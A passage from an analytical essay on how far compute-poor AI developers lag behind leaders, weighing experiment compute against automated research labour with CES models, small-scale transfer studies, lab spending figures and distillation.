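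No company or academic group appears to have published a randomised trial of this kind by early October 2026, though some recent work with AI agents comes close. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that coding agents scored higher in runs where they used more of their compute budget. The correlation was 0.55 over 312 runs, when runs were compared only with others that used the same agent and model. This doesn't show that compute caused the higher scores, because an agent whose search is going well may carry on and so use more compute. The agents that used less than a quarter of their budget still ran all 40 of the experiments that counted, but with methods that needed less compute.

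*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Every run has the same budget of 40 hours on a single chip, so it can show who uses scarce compute better, but not how much extra compute would help. *RSIGym* (2026) is closer to what Ho and Whitfill had in mind. It gives an AI research agent a budget to divide among generating data, training models and testing them, and lets the experimenter change the budget while keeping everything else the same. If the experimenter also varied the number or quality of the agents, it would become the cheaper trial that Cunningham and colleagues describe, but only for research problems small enough to fit the budget.

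## Whether small experiments can replace large ones

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can run as many experiments as the leader if each is a tenth of the size. It is then short of experiments only if small ones teach it less than large ones, and much of the disagreement about σ is over whether they do. How people count experiments determines whether the supply has been growing, level or shrinking, and whether a better algorithm relieves the shortage.

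### Counting near-frontier experiments

Whitfill and Wu calculate the number of near-frontier experiments as x · E / T, where x adjusts for how much small runs reveal about large ones. We take T to be the compute used in the largest training run.

Suppose a leading developer uses 1,000 units of compute a year on experiments and 100 on its largest training run, roughly the proportions estimated for OpenAI in 2024. It could run ten experiments as large as that training run, or 10,000 experiments that each use a thousandth as much compute (0.1 units).

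Now suppose the leader's algorithms become twice as efficient. A test model as capable as the old ones takes only 0.05 units, so the leader can train 20,000 of them. But its next 100-unit training run will also produce a better model, and a test at a thousandth of that run's size still takes 0.1 units, so the leader can run 10,000 of those, as before. Better algorithms make the experiments and the training run more productive by the same factor, so they don't change how many experiments the leader can run at a given fraction of the training run's size.

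The table adds three more cases, with x at 1,000 throughout. Algorithms improve only in the second row.

| Developer | Experiment compute | Largest training run | Experiments at the original capability | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader at the start | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Leader with algorithms twice as efficient | 1,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Leader with 4 times the experiment compute and a training run 10 times as large | 4,000 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
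| Follower that trains models a tenth the size of the leader's | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Follower that sizes its experiments for the leader's models | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

### Whether better algorithms relieve the shortage

In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson argues that sceptics are wrong to treat experiments as fixed when chips are fixed. As algorithms improve, the same chips run more automated researchers and also more experiments at a given capability. If F is the CES function and human staff are too few to matter, research effort becomes

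R = F(A·E, A·K/c) = A · F(E, K/c)

The efficiency of the algorithms, A, multiplies both inputs, so with constant returns to scale it comes out of the function. Research effort and its ceiling then double whenever efficiency doubles, whatever the value of σ. At ρ = −0.4, a doubling would raise the leader's ceiling from 5.7 to 11.3 times its old effort, and the follower's from 0.57 to 1.1. (The derivation is not Davidson's, but it follows from his claim.)

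Davidson expects sceptics to reply that a developer has to test ideas at close to the scale of its newest models. For example, if each experiment uses 1% of a company's compute, the company can never run more than 100 at once, however good its algorithms are. Whitfill and Wu give this reply some support, noting that algorithms that suited GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4. A developer that scales up may therefore lose some of its earlier progress.

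Davidson has two answers. First, researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller fractions of a full run, which would raise x in the formula. Second, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments. He argues that progress should have slowed if the number of these experiments limited it, and that it has not slowed.

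Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that the total stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of near-frontier experiments would fall by 18–34% a year, or 7- to 60-fold over a decade.

However, that count covers the whole world. Davidson guessed that developers' own number of experiments had stayed level or fallen slightly while their research labour rose tenfold. At ρ = −0.4, ten times the labour with a tenth of the experiments would cut research effort to 39% of its original level, which is hard to reconcile with steady progress. Ten times the labour with the same number of experiments would raise research effort 2.4-fold. Because companies keep many of their results secret, a company's own count is probably the better guide to its research.

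It is also possible that x has risen. Researchers have developed scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a large model's performance from a series of smaller ones, and ways to carry training settings over from small models to large ones. If these methods work, a developer can learn as much with fewer large experiments. The historical record would then support Davidson's other answer, because researchers would have made up for missing compute by getting more out of small runs, but it would not show that near-frontier experiments are unimportant.

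### What the two counts mean for a follower

Neither Davidson nor Whitfill and Wu compare two developers, so the follower's rows in the table are inferred from their definitions. The follower can run as many near-frontier experiments as the leader when each works at its own scale, but only a tenth as many if it wants methods that work at the leader's scale.

The follower could run far fewer experiments if it trained a model as large as the leader's. The follower in the table has 110 units of compute in total, so a 100-unit training run would leave 10 for experiments. If x is 1,000, that is enough for 100 near-frontier experiments, 1% of the leader's number.

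The choice of scale also changes how automation affects the gap. The next table uses the earlier example, in which automation raises the leader's labour to 1,001 units and the follower's to 101, but E now stands for near-frontier experiments. The figures come from the CES formula with α = 0.5.

| ρ | Follower's effort relative to the leader's, at its own scale | At the leader's scale |
|---|---|---|
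| 0 | 32% | 10% |
| −0.2 | 58% | 10% |
| −0.4 | 81% | 10% |
| −1 | 99% | 10% |

When it experiments at its own scale, the follower is short of researchers but not of experiments. This shortage matters less the more strongly experiments limit research. If ρ is well below zero and near-frontier experiments are the right measure, a follower with small models should therefore do research almost as fast as the leader. Its finished models would still be weaker. The calculation also assumes that both companies have equally good automated researchers, but the follower's might be worse because its models are smaller.

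### Slower progress at small scale

Equal research effort helps the follower less if the best improvements only benefit large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the 2025 paper tried to reproduce that gain by experiment.

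Researchers removed modern improvements one at a time from a small Transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) with 3.6 million parameters, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements were small, and their effects overlapped. Judging by their separate effects, four of the changes should together have made training 3.4 times as efficient, but they made it only 1.3 times as efficient. Overall, a modern Transformer was about six times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced.

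Gundlach and colleagues then trained both types at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 11 million for the LSTMs. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was about 6-fold at the weakest level of performance they compared and 26-fold at a stronger one. They extrapolated this trend to 2 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a computation), which they treat as the frontier in 2025. They estimate a total gain of 21,400-fold at that scale. Measured in orders of magnitude, 91% of this gain comes from two changes whose benefit depends on scale. These are the switch to Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, which corrects the balance between model size and training data.

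Cunningham and colleagues summarise Gundlach and colleagues' result as progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Both rates seem slightly high given the underlying figures. Gundlach and colleagues' total for 2012–2023 is 6,930-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. At small scale, they directly measured a sixfold gain, which is only about 1.2-fold a year. Even after adding innovations they had not tested, they put the small-scale gain at less than 100-fold, or at most 1.5-fold a year.

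These rates compare tiny models with the largest ones, but a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is much closer to the frontier than a tiny model is. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year while frontier compute grows 4.2-fold a year, which implies about 2.2-fold growth in the gain for each tenfold increase in compute. A follower that trains models with a tenth of the compute would therefore get a bit less than half the leader's efficiency gain from the same methods. This is a real handicap, but it is much smaller than the gap that would build up over a decade between rates of 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold a year.

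The extrapolation extends to over a million times the compute of the largest models in the study. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better training settings might narrow the gap between the two types of network. They did not experiment with training data or study the methods that companies apply after the main training run.

Their result also weakens Davidson's historical argument, although they do not discuss it. If the benefit of a 2017 invention keeps growing as companies buy more chips, measured efficiency at the frontier can keep rising even if research slows. Steady progress is then weaker evidence that researchers could run all the experiments they needed.

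Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version of this, in which better algorithms are useless beyond a level set by training compute. Under their formula, a follower with the leader's algorithms and a tenth of its training compute would score 1% of the leader's level on their capability index, instead of the 10% it would score if algorithms worked equally well at every scale. But they also suggest another explanation for the finding, which is that developers may have discovered methods that suit large models because they expected to train them. A developer that expected to stay short of chips would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

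### What past inventions cost

Useful ideas have often come from experiments that used little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that went into the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each one, it totals the compute used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and records the speed of the hardware.

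A team limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, could have developed about half of the innovations. A quarter needed almost no calculation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these still needed many chips for testing. ZeRO, a method that spreads training across machines, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. The experiments for the original Transformer ran on a single machine with less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. The Transformer accounts for most of the frontier gain in Gundlach and colleagues' study, yet it was one of the innovations that needed the least compute to develop.

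However, among innovations that needed significant computation, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% range 1.9 to 3.4). Compute for frontier training runs grew faster, at 4.2-fold a year, so these experiments have been shrinking relative to the largest models. This fits Davidson's suggestion that researchers can extrapolate from smaller and smaller fractions of a full run.

Barnett projects that by 2028 a typical innovation will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A follower with a tenth of the chips that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI would have 174,000, enough to run about 170 such projects at once if it used them for nothing else. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

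The data don't fully support that conclusion. Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in the papers, and he acknowledges that this leaves out failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale. If a team tries 20 ideas for each one that works, it could use 20 times as much compute as the published figure. He also treats every innovation as equally valuable, and a limit that ruled out half of them could still slow a follower considerably. His count excludes unpublished work at the companies with the most compute, where compute-intensive innovations are most likely. On the other hand, most of these teams had no strong reason to save compute, so some could probably have managed with less.

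### How well small results carry over

Recent studies have tested x more directly, by checking whether the best method for a small model is also the best for a larger one. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant to a follower, because its larger runs took about nine times as much chip time as its smaller ones, close to the gap between a leader and a follower with a tenth of its chips. The team trained 19 models of 1.2 billion parameters, each with a different published change to the Transformer, and compared their scores on 12 standard tests with those of an unchanged model. Only two of the changes improved scores by clearly more than chance would explain.

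They then tried 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. Nine models finished training, and in all nine the change helped or hurt as it had in the smaller model. But the seven that helped ranked in a quite different order, with a rank correlation of −0.27. Training broke down in all three attempts with one of the two clear improvements.

A follower that relied on the smaller runs would have avoided the harmful changes but adopted one that doesn't work at the larger scale. The difference in ranking between the two scales is weaker evidence, because it covers only seven changes, none of which had raised the smaller model's average score by more than 0.9 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues also used the same training settings for every change, and the one that failed might have worked with different settings.

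Poor settings may explain many of the failures of small experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the performance of one with 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not find a reliable scaling law. With 64 they found a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 8% of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28% at 134 million.

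This is one way that labour and small experiments can replace large ones. If training data grows in proportion to model size, 256 runs at 4 million parameters use about 6% as much compute as one run at 268 million. But 256 runs at 34 million use as much as four of the large runs, so the method saves compute only when the target model is much larger than the test models. Lourie and colleagues used it to work out where to place a Transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Researchers had taken years to settle that question. Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors grow when researchers extrapolate the exact performance of larger models, and that research on training data probably needs other techniques.

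Developers often use small experiments to choose training data, with mixed results. The standard approach, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), is to train a small model on each candidate dataset and compare the models. With models of 4 million parameters, this takes about a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train the billion-parameter model the data is for. If these comparisons were fully reliable, x would be 100,000.

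Small experiments are often unreliable guides to large ones. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which draws on more than 20,000 training runs, found that small models trained with ordinary settings can rank datasets wrongly. Reducing the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, raised the correlation between the small and large models' rankings above 0.92. A better understanding of small models therefore made up for some of the missing compute.

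Other choices depend on model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examined how many times a model should go through the same data when data is scarce. In one comparison, 36 passes worked better than 24 for a model with 35 million parameters, but 24 worked better at 80 million. A developer who tested only the smaller model would have chosen the wrong number for one little more than twice its size.

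So x can be very large for predicting how a model's basic accuracy improves with size, but much smaller for choosing between methods that may become unstable. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a case in which test models trained with a thousandth of the compute accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters. But it also points out that researchers have to train larger models to check whether results from small ones carry over. A follower that builds models a tenth the size of the leader's has enough compute to run those checks for its own models. If it later gets enough chips to match the leader's scale, it will have to check again which of its methods still work.

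## What laboratories spend and what their researchers report

AI companies divide their research budgets between chips and people. If they do so sensibly, the split shows how much each adds to their research today. Several companies' spending figures have become public since 2024, including those of some companies with few chips.

### What a budget reveals

Cunningham and colleagues derive the rule for any number of inputs. Let X_i be the amount of input i and p_i its price. A company that wants to achieve a given research effort R as cheaply as possible buys each input until

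p_i = μ · ∂R/∂X_i

where μ (mu) is the cost of a little more research effort, and is the same whichever input provides it. Multiplying both sides by X_i gives the company's spending on that input, so the input's share of total spending is

S_i = (∂R/∂X_i) · X_i / Σ_j (∂R/∂X_j) · X_j

With constant returns to scale, the denominator equals R, so S_i is the percentage by which research effort rises when input i increases by 1%. For experiments, this is the compute share α.

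The rule assumes that the company knows what its chips and staff contribute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the company is wrong, its spending still shows what it believes they contribute. The rule also assumes that the company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price, which is doubtful for chips.

Since AI systems began doing research, laboratories have paid for three inputs: human staff, experiments, and the inference compute that runs automated researchers. This inference compute is labour, although laboratories record it as compute. Published figures for research compute usually combine it with the compute used for experiments, which makes α look larger than it is.

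### OpenAI's budget in 2024

Ho and Whitfill based their estimate of α on OpenAI's budget for 2024, which reportedly included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. That makes compute 59% of the two combined. They get about 75% when they count only research staff, add stock compensation, and include more kinds of research spending. Their central estimate of 0.67 is the average of these two percentages.

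The $1 billion figure may be much too low. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI was spreading the cost of its research compute over several years. Epoch guesses two years, which would mean OpenAI bought $2 billion worth in 2024. OpenAI also spent $3 billion on what it called training compute. Nobody outside the company knows how it distinguishes training from research, so Epoch adds the two to get $5 billion.

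Epoch estimates the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced over about a year. The largest run was for GPT-4.5, which probably used 40,000–100,000 H100 chips for 90–165 days, at $1.50–3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. All the final runs together cost about $500 million, which leaves $4.5 billion for everything else. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last three months of the year.

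The value of α depends on which of these sums count as spending on experiments and on what the cost of staff includes. Whitfill and Wu assumed that salaries make up 40% of total pay, which would put OpenAI's full cost of staff at $1.75 billion. The table shows the shares calculated from these figures.

| What counts as experiments | α, salaries only ($0.7 billion) | α, full pay ($1.75 billion) |
|---|---|---|
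| Research compute as OpenAI reported it ($1 billion) | 59% | 36% |
| Research compute bought in 2024, on Epoch's guess ($2 billion) | 74% | 53% |
| All R&D compute except final training runs ($4.5 billion) | 87% | 72% |

The lowest figure is the least plausible, because it compares a single year's accounting charge for research compute with the full pay of everyone at the company, including sales staff. The highest leaves out shares given to employees and treats all $4.5 billion as spending on experiments, when some of it paid for synthetic data. Ho and Whitfill's 0.67 is a reasonable middle value, but a follower's pace depends heavily on where in the range α falls. With a Cobb-Douglas function, a follower with equal staff and a tenth of the experiments would work at 43% of the leader's pace if α were 0.36, and at 14% if it were 0.87.

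After ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, according to Ho and Whitfill's data. Weighting these rates by each input's share of spending implies that research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, with roughly three-quarters of that growth due to compute.

#### The same share with different ceilings

A spending share measures only the effect of small changes. The effect of large ones, such as having a tenth of the experiments or a hundred times the labour, depends on σ. The next table applies the CES formula with α at two-thirds in every row, so all three companies would divide their budgets in the same way today.

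| σ | Gain from 1% more experiments | Effort with half the experiments | Effort with a tenth of the experiments | Effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67% | 60% | 14% | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 0.67% | 63% | 22% | 4.6 times |
| 2.58 | 0.67% | 65% | 32% | 20 times |

The three differ little even when the experiments are halved. A company's accounts for one year therefore can't reveal σ, however accurate they are. Accounts for many years could, if they showed how the company changed its budget when prices changed, which is what Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

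### Rich and poor developers compared

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). The Chinese figures are the most reliable, because both companies had to publish detailed accounts before they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The table adds OpenAI for comparison. The last column is calculated from the other two.

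| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Compute as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $0.7 billion (salaries only) | 88% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion (includes other costs) | 59% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |

These shares include final training runs. Without those runs, MiniMax's and Z.ai's shares fall to about 70%, close to Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai both employ people who do no research, so their true shares are probably higher.

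The Anthropic figures came from press reports of the company's projections, and its stock-market filing suggests they were incomplete. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025, which implies costs of $12.65 billion, about $3 billion more than Epoch's total of $9.7 billion. If the difference were all staff pay, compute's share would be 41% instead of 59%.

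In the first half of 2026, which the filing also covers, Anthropic's operating costs were about $17 billion. Subtracting the cost of serving customers, partner fees and marketing leaves about $11.5 billion, of which Tom's Hardware estimates at least $5.93 billion was compute. Compute was therefore at least 52% of Anthropic's research spending, even if all the rest went to research staff. However, some of that compute runs Claude as a research assistant, so that part counts as labour.

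#### Short of both

The example so far gives the follower as many human researchers as the leader, but MiniMax, also a follower, has a smaller staff than OpenAI. MiniMax's 2025 spending rate was about one twenty-sixth of OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute, and about one twenty-seventh of its spending on staff, if OpenAI's full pay was $1.75 billion. Chinese developers pay less, so the gap in headcount is smaller. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of junior researchers at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. If MiniMax's staff earn half as much as OpenAI's, MiniMax has about one-fourteenth as many people.

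With α at two-thirds, the CES formula gives MiniMax a research effort equal to 4.6% of OpenAI's if ρ is −0.4, 4.7% if ρ is 0 and 4.9% if ρ is 0.61. The elasticity of substitution hardly changes the result because MiniMax is short of both inputs to a similar degree. It would matter a lot if MiniMax got much more of one input but not the other.

The difference in pay also allows a crude check on σ. If researchers are cheaper in China and chips cost the same, a company there should spend relatively more on compute when σ is below 1, and relatively less when σ is above 1. MiniMax spends $3.00 on compute for each dollar of staff pay, and Z.ai spends $2.50. OpenAI spends $2.90 if its full staff pay, including shares, is $1.75 billion, which would put σ at about 1. If only salaries count, it spends $7.10, which would put σ between 2.3 and 2.5. The estimate therefore depends on a guess about employees'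 shares. It also assumes that American and Chinese companies do the same kind of research.

#### How much goes on experiments

MiniMax uses a larger share of its R&D compute for final training runs than OpenAI or Z.ai does, as we would expect if followers skip some experiments. But this result depends on one product, the video model Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate used about 40% of the compute in MiniMax's final runs. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. The 12.2% figure is a lower bound because the calculation still includes compute used for Hailuo experiments.

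Both companies therefore spend several times as much on finding out what works as on training the models they release. They can read the leaders' papers and use the leaders' models, but other people's experiments evidently don't replace many of their own.

The split also changes from year to year. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI must therefore have been able to run more near-frontier experiments that year, which contradicts Whitfill and Wu's assumption of a fixed ratio.

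#### When money can't buy more chips

Spending shares understate the value of compute if a company can't get all the chips it wants. Suppose a company would pay twice the market price for more chips, but its supplier has none left. Its accounts record only the market price it paid for the chips it already has.

Anthropic seems to be in this position. It says in its filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". It also describes its compute as a single resource shared by all its work, so a chip that runs an experiment can't serve customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned an average of $6.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers, yet it used at least 66% of its compute for research, training and internal purposes, so it must expect a lot from that research. If a research chip is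 worth twice what Anthropic pays for it, compute's share of its research costs rises from 52% to 68%.

The company is selling shares, so it has reasons to describe its main problem as too many customers and to justify contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips. But misleading investors in such a filing is illegal, and the company's behaviour supports the claim. It devoted about half of its compute to research, training and internal use in the first half of 2025, and about two-thirds a year later. Lambert, who doubts that AI research is about to take off, had suggested watching for a fall in the share of compute that goes to research.

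American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, so they face a shortage that money alone can't solve. They can still rent chips abroad, and MiniMax uses only rented chips for its research. If Chinese developers can't rent as many chips as they want, the 70% share of their budgets that they spend on compute understates its value to them.

### What researchers say about more chips and more help

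Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, guessed in a 2024 interview that ten times the compute might make the company's Gemini programme about five times as fast. If speed rises with a fixed power of compute, his guess implies an exponent of about 0.70 (10^0.70 ≈ 5). This exponent is an estimate of how strongly research responds to compute, so it corresponds to α, which Ho and Whitfill put at 0.67. Epoch's factory estimate of σ is also 0.7, but that is a coincidence.

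On its own, the remark fits almost any view of substitution. In the CES formula, it fits a σ of 0.5 if α is 0.89, a σ of 1 if α is 0.70, and a σ of 2.58 if α is 0.54. It was also a quick answer about a whole programme, which includes final training runs as well as research.

A guess about compute becomes more useful alongside a guess about labour, because only one pair of values for α and ρ fits both. The surveys and interviews that Davidson and Houlden collected suggest that fully automated research, with roughly 900 times the labour, would be 10 to 28 times as fast. Combined with Douglas's remark, these figures imply a ρ between 0.04 and 0.18, or a σ between 1.04 and 1.22. Davidson and Houlden's own median of 8 implies a ρ of almost exactly zero. (These calculations treat speed as proportional to research effort and ignore duplicated work.)

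If these guesses are taken at face value, researchers seem to believe that labour and experiments are about as substitutable as in a Cobb-Douglas function, or slightly more so. But this result is sensitive to individual guesses. If Douglas had said three times as fast instead of five, a tenfold gain from automation would imply a ρ of about −0.17, and a follower with automated researchers would be limited much more by experiments than by labour. The reader of Whitfill and Wu's forum post who guessed that doubling Anthropic's chips would raise its output by only 18% implied a power of 0.24, far below Douglas's. The guesses also come from different people thinking of different companies, and nobody has seen research done with 900 times the labour.

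#### Reports of what AI already adds

Researchers can report more confidently on the help they already get from AI. Cunningham and colleagues have gathered several such reports. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff said about four times. Each Anthropic engineer now adds about eight times as much code to the company's software per day as in 2024.

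Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Anthropic's staff were rating their own product, and an influential 2025 study found that AI tools made software engineers less productive. Even if the fourfold figure is right and amounts to four times the labour, with α at two-thirds, research effort would rise only 1.6-fold if σ is 1 and 1.5-fold if σ is 0.71. Experiments would already be holding back most of the gain in both cases, but the results are too close to tell from today's pace of progress which value of σ is correct.

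In July 2026, OpenAI announced that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, and OpenAI didn't say how large it had become. The announcement was part of the launch of GPT-5.6, so the company had an interest in showing how useful its models were. Still, those chips could have run experiments, and OpenAI decided that running coding assistants was a better use for them. The assistants may be replacing human programmers' work, in which case the change isn't evidence that labour can replace experiments.

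### What companies with few chips say and do

Statements from companies with few chips are less informative than their financial accounts. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening", according to Epoch. The remark is more credible because the head of a company that wants investors has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is. But Chinese developers would benefit if their government responded to a widening gap by giving them more chips or money. In the part Epoch quotes, Tang also doesn't say whether the cause is chips or people.

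Epoch considers whether such companies could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute by inventing better algorithms than their rivals. DeepSeek is the best example of a company that has tried. It developed MLA, which reduces the memory that a running model needs, and GRPO, a method of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that needs less compute. A company short of compute has a strong incentive to look for such savings. It may also be more willing to try risky ideas, because its failed training runs cost less than a leading company's.

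However, Epoch thinks that the companies with the most compute probably find new algorithms faster. They can run more experiments, and some improvements work best in very large models. They also pay more, so they can hire many of the best people. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed scaling laws, modern language models based on the Transformer, and reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

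This record can't be used to separate the effect of chips from the effect of people, because the same companies had more of both, but it does suggest that the two shortages are connected. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there, and Epoch guesses that higher pay is part of the reason. A developer with fewer chips that hopes to compensate with better staff has to compete for those people with richer companies.

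### How far behind the followers' models are

The gap between the best American and Chinese models has changed little over time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have also trailed the best closed ones by a roughly constant interval, though this is partly the same finding because many open-weight models are Chinese. If followers did research much more slowly than leaders, one might expect these gaps to have widened.

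Epoch AI's explanation is that the compute gap probably hasn't changed much either, though it is unsure. The gap in compute for final training runs has grown somewhat, and it may grow more because American companies are expanding fast. Epoch reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

Individual breakthroughs spread quickly. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies produced their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI announcing its first, o1. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's version, R1, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a tenth of its speculative figure for o1. These delays of months are far shorter than the roughly two years expected for a follower that has a tenth of the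 leader's compute and copies nothing.

#### Copying and distillation

Copying lets a follower skip experiments, so its research speed can't be inferred from its models. One way to copy is to train a model on a better model's answers, which the industry loosely calls distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges. Anthropic has an interest in making the accusation, because these companies are its competitors.

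Distillation doesn't need much data. About four billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) are enough to pass R1's abilities on to another model, and Epoch thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But small models can't acquire all of a larger model's abilities. R1 scored 97.3% on a set of mathematics problems and 71.5% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A distilled model with 14 billion parameters scored 93.9% and 59.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% and 33.8%.

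Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute disadvantage several times smaller but doesn't eliminate it. This could distort the measured lag. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a follower that has the leader's algorithms but trains with a tenth of the compute is about a year behind. If distillation has the same effect as using five times as much compute, the lag shrinks to less than four months. The follower could achieve this without making any discoveries, provided it could also copy the leader's algorithms.

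Other factors distort the lag in the opposite direction or in ways that are hard to predict. Leaders can keep their best models to themselves, which makes followers look closer than they are. Distilled models may do well on popular tests and badly on other work. Leaders also learn from followers, especially those that publish their models and methods. Even with no copying, a constant lag wouldn't mean that leader and follower put in equal research effort, since the follower has easier improvements left to find.

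### The figures that laboratories could publish

Better data on spending would help more than further study of finished models. Cunningham and colleagues consider three gaps most important: how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how the companies divide their research budgets, and how much AI systems contribute to the research. The table lists the requests most relevant to comparing a leader with a follower.

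| Subject | What is known | What they ask laboratories to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Estimates of growth from 1.5-fold a year (for small models) to 10-fold a year | Training compute of models since 2024, and efficiency at several scales |
| Human researchers | Total headcounts | Staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately |
| Experiments | A few estimates of compute other than final runs | Spending by research area and over time |
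| Inference for research | No figures for spending | Spending by research area and over time |
| Total research budget | Compute spending at a few companies | Annual totals, with an index of what chips and staff cost |
| AI's contribution | Surveys, and tests on artificial problems | Results on real training problems for people, AI agents and mixed teams |
| Substitution | Whitfill and Wu's inconclusive estimates | Trials with random amounts of labour and compute, or a survey of managers |

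The price index is necessary because wages and chip prices move so differently. If a company's research budget triples while the prices it pays stay the same, its research effort has tripled. If the price of compute halves over the same period, its research effort has more than tripled. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that each company work out its own index, since no standard one fits AI research.

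Anyone studying followers would benefit most from separate figures for experiments and for inference. Combined with staff costs, these would give α directly, without the guesses behind OpenAI's range of 36% to 87%. A few years of such figures would also show whether companies move chips towards experiments as automated researchers become cheaper, which is expected if σ is low.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep these numbers secret, because competitors could use them to see which research areas look promising. So far, the most detailed figures have come from companies that had to publish accounts before selling shares. Even those accounts leave out the most important figure, which is how a company divides its chips between training, research and serving customers. Anthropic's filing, for example, gives the company's total bill for compute but not this split.

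## How the gap changes as AI improves AI

If φ in Jones's law is below 1, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The leader has already found more improvements, so its next one is harder to find than the follower's. A follower with a steady tenth of the leader's research effort therefore falls behind quickly at first, then more slowly, and eventually improves as fast as the leader, but from a lower level.

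### How many years the follower is behind

Dividing Jones's law by A gives the percentage rate at which a company's algorithms improve:

g_A = θ · R^λ / A^(1−φ)

Leader and follower improve at the same rate once

A(follower) / A(leader) = [R(follower) / R(leader)]^(λ/(1−φ))

The estimate of this exponent for OpenAI is about 0.95. With a tenth of the leader's effort, the follower's algorithms therefore end up 11% as efficient, so it needs nine times the compute to train an equally good model. The leader's algorithms were that good when its own effort was a tenth of today's. The lag in years is the time the leader has taken since then:

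lag = ln[R(leader) / R(follower)] / g_R

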